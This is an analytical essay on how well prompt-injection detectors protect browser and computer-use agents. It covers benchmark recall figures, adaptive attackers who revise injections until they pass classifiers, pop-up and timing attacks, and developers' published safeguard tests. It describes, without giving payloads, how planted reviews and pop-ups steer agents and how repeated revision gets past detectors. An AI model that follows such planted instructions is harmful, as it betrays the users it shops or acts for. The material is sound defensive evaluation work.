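Liu and colleagues report an average recall of 38% for GPT-4o in *WAInjectBench*, while Du and colleagues report 55% in the SnapGuard paper, even though their results for each attack are close. The averages differ because Liu and colleagues count every image equally. The hard attacks therefore dominate their average, which includes 500 WebInject images, of which GPT-4o caught none, and only 84 WASP images, of which it caught 93%. Du and colleagues average the eight recall figures regardless of the number of images, and count VPI-Bench twice because they split it. Applying their method to Liu and colleagues' results also gives 55%.

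Neither average predicts recall in real use, which depends on how often attackers use each method. The rates for individual attacks are more informative, but they are dated because GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, the open model both teams tested, have been superseded. LLaVA-1.5 flagged nothing when prompted, which probably reflects the limits of that model more than those of image judges. Newer models may read a crowded screen better, but it is less clear that they would notice pixel changes designed to be imperceptible.

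### What SnapGuard detects

SnapGuard has an average recall of 66%. Its average false-positive rate is 9%, the mean of 4% on single pictures and 14% on screenshots. A computer-use agent mostly looks at screenshots. At the 14% rate, a task with ten independent harmless screens would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm.

Du and colleagues' target of a 5% false-positive rate applied only to the picture branch. The word branch, which searches for suspicious phrases, raises false alarms of its own. With the picture branch switched off, the average false-positive rate was still 5%, so each branch seems to contribute about half of the total. If Du and colleagues used the benchmark's images as published, the 722 screenshots show only 361 pages, each with and without numbered boxes around the clickable elements, which makes the 14% rate less certain. With 361 independent pages, its 95% interval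 runs from about 10 to 18%.

Turning off SnapGuard's picture branch lowered average recall from 66 to 49% across eight sets of attacks, a total loss of 136 percentage points. SnapGuard's recall on WebInject and on single VWA-Adv pictures adds up to 128 points, and neither attack puts instructions on the screen for the word branch to find. Nearly all of the picture branch's benefit therefore probably comes from these two sets. Recall on the same kind of altered picture falls from 75 to 13% when the picture is part of a full page, presumably because the rest of the page dominates the measurement.

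Surprisingly, a change too slight for people to notice shifts a measurement of the whole image by a large amount. The branch might instead be detecting a difference in size or compression between the attacked and harmless images. Comparing clean and attacked copies of the same image, prepared in the same way, would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Text detectors on recognised text

Du and colleagues also ran five ordinary text detectors on the words recognised in each screenshot. PromptArmor did best, with an average recall of 29%. It caught 76 to 78% of the VPI-Bench attacks but none of the pop-ups. The other four each had an average recall of 7% or less. One of them, Prompt Guard, caught 55% of the EIA attacks and none of the others.

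Du and colleagues explain that many of these attacks don't rely on explicit instructions. The altered pictures don't, but all the EIA screenshots in the benchmark contain one. When Liu and colleagues gave the detectors those instructions as separate passages, DataSentinel caught 98% of them and PromptArmor 92%. On text recognised from the screenshots, the detection rates fell to 2% and 39%. The recognition program may have missed faint words, or the detectors may have missed a short instruction within a full page of text. The tests don't separate these causes, but a developer could by checking whether the instruction appears in the recognised text and then scoring that text in short segments.

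A screenshot can also contain evidence of an attack that its text lacks. Text detectors missed nearly all the instructions in pop-ups because other text surrounded them, but GPT-4o caught at least 75% of the same attacks from screenshots. Liu and colleagues suggest that screenshots help because a pop-up visibly changes the structure of the page.

### Where errors come from

Shrinking a screenshot to fit an image model can make small text illegible, as in BrowseSafe-Guard's thumbnail. This is a risk when the agent sees more detail than its classifier, for example because it can zoom in on part of the screen. If the agent receives the same small image, it can't read the text either. Du and colleagues added random noise to screenshots to imitate poor image quality, and SnapGuard's F1 rose slightly. Noise doesn't remove small letters the way shrinking does, so this result doesn't rule out the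 problem.

SnapGuard reads each screenshot twice, inverting nearly white areas the second time to reveal low-contrast text. Without the second reading, average recall fell from 66% to 57%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the first reading of a government form yields only ordinary form text, but the second reveals fragments of an instruction to override the user's task.

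Tiles keep small text legible, but like text segments, each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If BrowseSafe-Guard's errors on four tiles and a thumbnail were independent, a false-positive rate of about 1.2% on each of the five would produce the overall rate of 6.08%. Tiles can also remove context, such as by showing the rival's sentence without the heading that identifies it as a customer review. Even when tiles overlap, an instruction whose parts are far apart on the page can be split between them.

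The same thing can happen across screens, as in the attacks described earlier that were split between two pages. Neither benchmark measures this well. Liu and colleagues score single images and passages, and only 72 of the 38,675 injections in *BrowseSafe++* are placed across pages.

Like the review with the false recall claim, pictures can mislead an agent without instructing it. The combined text detectors caught 8% of the 204 VWA-Adv captions that contained no explicit instruction. An image judge that flagged anything persuasive might catch more, but it would also flag most advertising.

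Harmless dialogs cause the opposite error, a false positive. Cookie notices, login prompts and security warnings cover part of the page and urge the user to click, as malicious pop-ups do. Liu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 as a detector, and it flagged 12% of harmless screenshots but only 0.4% of harmless single pictures. Dialogs and other interface elements may explain this gap, although screenshots differ from product pictures in other ways too. A direct test would compare real dialogs with malicious ones of the same design and report a separate false-positive rate for the real dialogs.

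### A full page and the agent's window

The *BrowseSafe++* screenshots show each page from top to bottom, but an agent usually sees only the part that fits in its window. If the kettle's product page is 6,000 pixels tall and the window shows 800, the agent needs at least eight screenshots to see everything. It might buy the kettle without scrolling to the rival's review. A detector that flags the full page would count as correct on the benchmark, even though the agent never saw the injection.

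The benchmark's error rates also don't carry over to single windows. A classifier on a live agent checks each window separately, and successive windows overlap as the agent scrolls, so one harmless passage can trigger several false alarms. Windows cut sentences off at the edges and show menus that open only after a click, which a capture of the untouched page would miss. On a desktop, a screenshot may also include the browser's own buttons, other programs and notifications. Training on complete web pages gives a detector few examples of these.

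*BrowseSafe++* also doesn't measure detection of injections that are invisible in the image, because Chen and colleagues kept only those that appeared in every view. The 7% miss rate therefore covers only injections that passed a check for visibility. About 8% of the pages have labels such as "HTML comment" or "hidden form field", which refer to places that a browser doesn't normally display. The labels may describe where the injection was originally located, or the check may have let some invisible injections through.

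Many agents combine screenshots with the page's code, where hidden text can still reach them, so these agents need a check on both.

### Pages that change between the check and the click

Even a correct verdict on a screenshot applies only to the moment it was taken. The page can change while the agent's model is choosing its next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the Forbes home page in which an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent was about to click, so the click opens the advertisement. Nobody attacked the agent, but a site's owner could time such a change deliberately.

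Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the page is in state *s*₁ when the agent observes it and *s*₂ when the agent performs action *a*. Jiang and colleagues define the agent as vulnerable when:

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. A page that changes somewhere other than the target button meets only the first condition, and the click still reaches the right button.

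Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. The cases covered three types of change:

- The layout changes, so that a click at the same position hits something else.
- The information changes. In one case the user wants a ticket for at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

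All ten agents failed on at least one type, and the agents that relied on screenshots failed on all three. Agents that select an element in the page's code often withstood layout changes, because the action either reaches the intended element or fails. Selecting an element this way didn't help when the button stayed the same and the price beside it changed. The constructed cases were timed to change while the agent was planning, so they show that agents don't notice such changes, but not how often they happen on ordinary pages.

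In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the time between screenshot and click over ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, which is long enough for the screen to change before the click. Xu's attacker is much more powerful than someone who posts a review, because the attacker already has a program running on the user's desktop.

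An injection classifier can't solve this problem by scoring the first screenshot more accurately, because the change comes later and may contain no instruction. Both papers instead propose a second check, immediately before the action, that compares the current state with the earlier one. Jiang and colleagues' version records changes to the page's code and layout during planning, and if any are relevant, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the unprotected interval from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. However, the check could cancel many harmless actions on pages where prices or advertisements update constantly.

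Xu's method compares a new screenshot with the old one, both around the intended click and across the whole screen, and also looks for new windows. This takes less than 0.1 seconds. It stopped all 180 attacks in the main test that changed something visible. It stopped only 1 of the 45 attacks that changed what a click would do without changing the picture, and only because ordinary movement in the browser happened to trigger it. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but by the calculation given earlier the true rate could still be as high as 10%. It also cancels an action when more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the click area have changed noticeably, which a video or a rotating banner could easily cause.

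A slow injection classifier lengthens the interval between screenshot and click if the program holds each click until the verdict arrives. At 14.5 seconds per screenshot, the GPT-4o judge would more than double Xu's average interval, even if it ran while the agent was planning. The program therefore has to compare the current screen with the screenshot after the classifier finishes. If the screen has changed, the program should take a new screenshot and scan it before the agent chooses another action.

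## Tests against attackers who revise their injections

All the recall figures so far come from injections whose wording was fixed before the test. They are upper limits on how well a detector does against someone who revises, because that person can always fall back on the original wording if nothing else works better. Let *X* be all the injections an attacker could write for a page and *x*₀ the one in the test collection:

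min P(flag *x*) over all *x* in *X* ≤ P(flag *x*₀)

The right side of the inequality is the detector's recall on the test injection, and the left side is its recall on the wording it handles worst. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the rival's kettle review a score of 0.94, and the rival rewrites the review until a version scores 0.4. Recall is still 100% on the original review but zero on the version that agents now read. The size of the gap, which the inequality doesn't give, depends on how much the attacker learns from each failure and on whether the versions that pass still persuade the agent. Attackers who are less skilled than the people who wrote the test could also do worse than the test suggests.

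### Seven agents and up to 64 attempts

Chen and colleagues measured the gap with BrowseSafe-Adapt, an automated attacker that starts from the injections in their benchmark. They ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents, in a sandbox stocked with files, messages and invented private data. They defined success for each task beforehand, and a verifier applied the same definition to every attempt. Some goals require the agent to give a particular answer, such as recommending the rival's kettle, while others require it to change something in the sandbox, for example by sending a message. The verifier checks changes to the sandbox directly, but a language model judges the agent's answers, so the results for goals that require a sandbox change are probably more reliable.

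The first attempt uses the original injection. After each failed attempt, the program restores the sandbox, and other language models examine what the agent did and revise the injection. They can't change the user's request or the rest of the page. The search ends at the first success or after 64 attempts.

| Agent | Original injection | Revised, goals that change something | Revised, answer-only goals | Revised, all goals |
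|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The success rates of the original injections don't predict which agents will resist revised ones. Fewer of the originals succeeded against Kimi K2 than against Sonnet 5, but revised injections succeeded against Kimi K2 three times as often. A developer who compared the two on fixed attacks alone would have picked the agent more vulnerable to revised ones.

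The attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven agents, on 314 tasks. On 284 of those tasks (90%), they also succeeded against the other six. If an attacker can find a working injection for the most resistant agent, one almost always exists for the others too, though it might not be the same one, because each agent had its own search. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may resist revised injections better.

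### The same search with a detector

None of these agents had a classifier. Chen and colleagues then repeated the search against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking the Markdown version of each page and a notice replacing each page it flagged. The tasks, verifier and search procedure were unchanged.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
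| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| The same, answer-only goals | 98.00% | 91.29% |
| The same, goals that change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Mean attempts per task (64 if none succeeded) | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, which is close to its recall on the benchmark. If every revision independently had the same 5.47% chance of passing, at least one injection would have passed within eight attempts on about 36% of tasks. Attacks succeeded on 60% of tasks within eight attempts, and almost all the successes were on pages that the detector had passed. The revised injections must therefore have passed much more often than the originals.

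The detector did raise the total number of attempts per success, from about 10 to about 20. All 64 attempts failed on 162 tasks with the detector, compared with 66 tasks without it. The detector most affects attackers who give up early, since it lowered attack success by 19 points after 8 attempts but only 9 points after 64.

These results don't set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could do. With the detector in place, attack success was 69.63% after 16 attempts, and the next 48 attempts succeeded on nearly half of the remaining tasks. A longer search would probably have succeeded on more tasks, and a different search method might need fewer attempts.

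The user may not notice a successful attack. The protected agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the sandbox. A shopper could receive the right kettle and never learn that the agent had messaged a stranger.

### Revised attacks on screenshots

Chen and colleagues tested the detector only on Markdown pages, so they have no direct evidence about screenshots. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on screenshots in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, allowing the attacker at most 10 attempts per page. The attacker places a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice on a familiar website. Only the page's code shows that the pop-up's button leads to a harmful download or a page the attacker controls. The attacker knows how each defence works but has no access to its internal parameters.

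The table shows how often the attack reached its final step, first for browser agents and then for computer-use agents. The first results column covers pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*, which openly state what the attacker wants. WARD is a small vision-language model trained to detect injections, and DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's request.

| Defence | Explicit pop-ups, fixed | Ordinary-looking pop-ups, fixed | Ordinary-looking pop-ups, revised |
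|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% / 82.7% | 89.3% / 92.0% | Not tested |
| WARD (2 billion parameters) | 0% / 0% | 87.0% / 91.5% | 92.0% / 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0% / 17.3% | 15.9% / 24.3% | 80.6% / 78.3% |
| DeAction | 0% / 32.7% | 70.4% / 60.9% | 74.1% / 88.3% |

WARD stopped every explicit pop-up but almost none of the ordinary-looking ones, even before revision, so its failure comes mainly from the type of attack. Revision made the largest difference to SnapGuard. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from its measurement of the whole image, and with the computer-use agent, SnapGuard often flagged the attacker's landing page, which was almost empty. This supports the earlier suspicion that the measurement responds to plain pages, and a legitimate login page can be just as plain.

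DeAction checks actions rather than pages, and it held up better than the others with browser agents. But it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 browser runs on harmless pages, which means much of its protection came from stopping the agent whether or not it was under attack.

Across all the defences, revised attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. That average overstates the effect of revision, because the agent was an 8-billion-parameter open model, and about nine in ten of the fixed pop-ups succeeded against it without any defence. Fewer would probably succeed against a stronger agent. The rise in successful attacks against SnapGuard is better evidence of the effect of revision, because most fixed attacks had failed against it.

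### An earlier contest with human attackers

Language models wrote the revisions in both experiments. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that produced the largest public record of people revising injections to get past detectors. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Each submission was an email to a simulated user whose assistant, based on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, read and summarised messages. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, pass the detector and make the assistant send a specified message.

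Participants knew which defence they faced and learned after each submission which of these steps had worked. They could not see the assistant's reply. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

The detectors were a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, a language model used as a judge, and TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the email. The contest also used spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them. The success rates below are for GPT-4o-mini in the scenario where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email.

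| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Mean attempts before first success | Recall on first-phase attacks | False-positive rate on office emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All defences together | 17% | Not reported | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the emails that had made the assistant call its email tool, but about a third of the teams still got past it, because a team could keep trying and needed only one email to pass. The mean number of attempts covers four scenarios and counts only teams that eventually succeeded. The number of attempts varied greatly between teams. The last two columns come from tests after the contest, which may have used different detector thresholds.

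Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded. In the first phase, the assistant called its email tool in response to about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged, but only 4% of those that no detector flagged. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff between evading detection and persuading the assistant. If so, a detector reduces attack success by more than one would expect from its recall, because the injections it misses are less persuasive. Part of the difference may also arise because some participants sent harmless emails to see how the detectors responded.

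These rates describe 2024 models and defences, not current products. The contest is still useful evidence of how well trial and error can work against a detector that catches nearly everything.

### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Security researchers usually assume attackers have ample resources, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made this assumption and bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with success rates above 90%.

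*Fair ASR* (2026) argues that jailbreak tests with unlimited calls misrepresent what real attackers can do, because providers impose quotas and rate limits. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Researchers have chosen very different limits for injection tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) allows 200 evaluations per case, arguing that fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses one injection per task and leaves out adaptive attackers, so that every defence faces the same attack. This makes the defences easier to compare, but it doesn't show how well any of them would withstand revised injections.

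Injections succeed more often when the attacker can make more attempts. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the original injections succeeded on 1.4% of tasks, and success reached 60% after several revisions. But a quota on model calls doesn't limit injections the way it limits attacks sent directly to the model, because a rival seller who plants an injection in a review never calls the shopper's agent. A single review reaches every agent that opens the page, and the shoppers pay for the model calls.

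An attacker can also rehearse in private and post only the version that worked. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two others with the same defence. Average success rates were between 84 and 95%. The pages usually worked about as well when the new agents had no defence, so most of the defences added little protection. This test assumes that the attacker can rehearse against the same defence. That is easy if the detector can be downloaded, but if it runs only inside a product, the attacker would need an account there.

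### Less feedback

BrowseSafe-Adapt is told which conditions of its goal each attempt failed to meet, and it can see what the agent did. A seller who puts an injection in a review, by contrast, might see only whether sales go up. *CoER* (2026) measured the effect of feedback on an attacking model limited to three injections per case. With full feedback, the model succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases against a 9-billion-parameter agent. Without any, it succeeded in 29.57%, about three-quarters as many.

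That comparison probably understates the value of feedback in a longer search, because three attempts give an attacker little chance to use it. The attacking model had also been trained for the task, so it had already learned much of what works. The agent had no separate detector, and feedback may matter more when an injection has to both pass a classifier and get the agent to follow it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model write 500 new injections based on the types of attack that had worked in the contest, and tried each without revision. Of the 500, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Neither model had a detector, but the result shows that attackers can use what others learned from feedback without receiving any themselves.

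### Banned accounts

*Fair ASR* notes that a provider may warn or suspend a user who repeatedly submits hostile queries. This could stop an attacker who tests injections through an account on the agent product. It seems less likely to stop someone who only posts on web pages. If a seller puts an injection in a review on a shop's site, for example, the shop controls the seller's account, not the agent's provider. The provider would have to report the review to the shop or stop its agents from opening the page.

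The nearest evidence on how well such limits work comes from research on distillation, where attackers copy a model by collecting its answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes how providers respond with quotas, monitoring for coordinated activity and enforcement of their terms. It also cites an allegation by OpenAI that DeepSeek routed queries through third parties to avoid detection. This suggests that well-funded attackers may get around account limits, but it doesn't show how many ordinary attackers give up. None of the injection experiments described here included bans, so they can't show how much bans would lower success rates.

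### Retrained detectors

Developers can also retrain a detector on new attacks. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on their attack pages, and attack success fell from 87.0% to 0% for browser agents and from 91.5% to 0% for computer-use agents. But the share of harmless versions of the same pop-ups that WARD flagged rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser agents and to 38.9% for computer-use agents. It also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*, compared with none before. The retrained detector seems to have learned to recognise pop-ups in general. Training on matched harmless copies, as Chen and colleagues did for BrowseSafe-Guard, might reduce these false alarms. The starting rates of 87.0% and 91.5% are for the fixed pop-ups, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the attacker revised them again.

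For the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions for the assistant, and blocked the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them. Participants then had five weeks to try again and made another 90,916 submissions. None succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This is the best evidence here that defenders can keep up with attackers, although the contest was short and the organisers changed too many things at once to tell which of them helped. Updating the text classifier wasn't enough by itself, since the new version caught 68% of the successful tool calls from the first phase but only 49% of those from the second.

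How often a developer would need to retrain a detector depends on how quickly real attacks change. Chen and colleagues sorted 30,552 distinct injections from live websites by type of attack, position on the page and goal. The injections seen by the end of 2025 covered 481 combinations of the three. The first three quarters of 2026 yielded about 15,500 distinct injections but added only 42, 72 and 19 new combinations. Most attackers therefore seem to reuse familiar approaches, which favours a detector trained on past attacks. The low success rates of the original injections also suggest that few attackers had tuned them against current agents. However, the counts would exclude any attacker who had learned to evade the filters that selected these pages.

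## Evidence from developers' tests and deployed browser agents

Developers can test classifiers that outsiders cannot download, and they can record what their agents read on live websites. Most of the figures they publish are attack success rates for a whole product, which combine the classifier's effect with the model's own resistance. Isolating the classifier's effect requires testing the same model against the same attacks, with and without the classifier.

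### Anthropic's input scan and action check

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes two separate checks. An input scan, which the company calls a prompt injection probe, inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags content that looks like a planted instruction. An action check examines the model's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Many of the company's products run the input scan, and some offer auto mode, which combines both checks.

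Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in which classifiers decide whether to approve the agent's actions, instead of the user. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic worries about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, though attentive users might also approve most requests, since most are probably harmless. Users could already avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, which needs configuring for each new capability, or by turning the requests off, which is unsafe in most situations.

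### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July 2026 that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The system card confirms this figure, but only for auto mode. Anthropic ran the test in its Claude Cowork product, using web environments that were not in the model's training data. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the injections. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the injection, in a screenshot or the page's text. A program in each environment checked whether the attack worked. Each scenario allowed ten attempts.

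The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
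| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |

The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are better evidence for the safeguards than the result for Opus 5, because more attacks succeeded against those models without safeguards. About 400 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode. The model and the scenarios were the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the two safeguards together, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

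It also leaves out a configuration that people use, with the input scan on and auto mode off. Cowork always runs the scan, and Anthropic removed it only to measure the bare model. A user who leaves auto mode off therefore has more protection than the middle column shows and less than the last column shows.

By the earlier calculation for samples with no failures, attacks could still succeed in about 2.3% of similar scenarios. They could succeed more often if attackers revised their injections against auto mode itself. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't state which configuration the red-teamers practised on. If they practised on the bare model, the test of auto mode was closer to one with fixed injections, and the earlier results suggest that revised attacks might sometimes succeed. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully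 solved.

Another uncertainty is which goals the attackers had. A program can easily check whether an agent sent a message or changed a file, but not whether a recommendation was honest. In the independent test described earlier, Chen and colleagues succeeded against Sonnet 5, without a classifier, on 7.9% of tasks where the goal was to change something and on 40.6% where the goal was only to get a particular answer. Anthropic's 9 of 129 scenarios is 7.0%, close to the lower figure, though this may be a coincidence because the two tests allowed different numbers of attempts. If Anthropic's scenarios mostly involved actions, the 0% is weak evidence about an injection that makes the agent recommend the rival's kettle. That attack needs no dangerous tool call, so only the input scan could catch it.

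Anthropic published no false-alarm rates with these results, and a check that blocked every tool call would also have scored 0%. Auto mode doesn't block every call, since people use it to get work done, but readers can't tell from the card how many harmless tasks it interrupts.

### The input scan without the action check

For coding and computer use, Anthropic tested the input scan alone. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. For models using extended thinking, the table again gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

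| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, input scan | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, input scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |

Opus 4.8 again gives the most reliable comparison, because the other models had few successful attacks for the scan to stop. With Opus 4.8, the scan cut successful attempts by 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. Without extended thinking, the reductions were 76% and 40%. This fits the evidence that injections are harder to detect in screenshots than in text. But the two settings also used different scenarios and attacks, and 14 scenarios is a small sample.

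In computer use, the scan barely changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. For Opus 4.8, the number rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance. In those scenarios, the average success rate per attempt fell from about 14% to 9%. If every attempt had the same chance, the attacker would need about 11 attempts for a first success instead of 7, which matters little when 200 are allowed. In the other six scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. BrowseSafe-Guard also delayed attackers more than it stopped them.

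The effect was larger for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

The results for the scan alone allow a rough estimate of how much the action check contributed in the browser test. With auto mode on, about 0.25% of the attacks that would have worked against Opus 4.8 still did. In the other two settings, between 24 and 72% of such attacks got past the input scan. If the scan did about as well in the browser, the action check must have stopped about 99% or more of the rest. The estimate fails if the browser version of the scan is much better than the others. Otherwise,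 most of the drop to nearly zero came from checking whether actions are dangerous rather than from recognising injections in what the agent reads.

Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. That separation makes shared failures less likely, but an injection that resembles an ordinary part of the user's task could still pass both. For example, an agent asked to buy a kettle might read a polite, planted note saying that the kettle is out of stock and that shoppers should order a rival's instead. The note looks like shop information, and the resulting purchase looks like the one the user requested.

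### Two generations of safeguards in a browser extension

An earlier Anthropic post about its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, compares two versions of the safeguards on the same four models. An internal program attacked the models by trying and combining techniques Anthropic knows to be effective, with 100 attempts per environment. The success rates count only attacks that the model encountered.

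| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each row shows a single model, so the differences within a row come from the safeguards. The improved version stopped 80 to 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The original version, which people had when they used the extension during its preview, did little against this attacker. It stopped about 22% of those attacks for the two Sonnet models, and its effect for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 is too small to distinguish from chance, given 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure.

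These figures measure the combined effect of the safeguards, so they don't isolate the classifier's contribution. The attacker also used known techniques, which a developer can include in a classifier's training data. PIGuard and BrowseSafe-Guard had a similar advantage because they were tested against fixed attacks.

### What the model contributes

Changing the model can lower attack success more than adding a scan. In computer use, the input scan lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, while replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 and running no scan lowered it to 0.54%. In the browser test, the same replacement lowered the rate from 31.5% to 3.70%. A product's attack success rate can therefore fall sharply between releases even if its classifier hasn't improved.

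The coding results exaggerate this kind of progress because Anthropic trained the Shade attacker against earlier models and then used it to test the latest ones.

Models also vary in ways that are hard to predict. Mythos 5 resisted nearly every attack in coding and computer use, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it in the browser, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 in computer use. With auto mode on, the success rate in the browser was at or near zero for all four models. A separate check is useful because it can compensate when a new model is unexpectedly weak in one setting. New models arrive often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed the one for Opus 5 within six weeks.

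Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Gray Swan built a benchmark of injections with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition and that worked against several models. Anthropic reports these chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
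|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The Claude models ran without added safeguards, so their rates reflect the models alone. The others ran on their public services, which may include a classifier. If they do, the table understates how much the models themselves differ; otherwise, it compares the models alone. Either way, the table doesn't measure how well any company's classifier works.

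The benchmark results also imply that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases. If the attempts were independent and each had a 3.1% chance of success, the second figure would be about 38%. It is lower because repeated attempts on the harder scenarios often all fail.

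In *VPI-Bench*, the highest deception rates were 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, but this gap also doesn't show how much a classifier helps. Anthropic's scanning of the screenshots its computer-use agents receive may explain some of the difference. However, the two groups of agents differ in their models, their training and how they read and control a page. Each figure is also a maximum from a single platform, possibly a different one for each group. Measuring the classifier's effect would require running one agent on the same 306 cases with and without it. *VPI-Bench* does report that existing defences brought only limited improvements.

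### Google's simulated web

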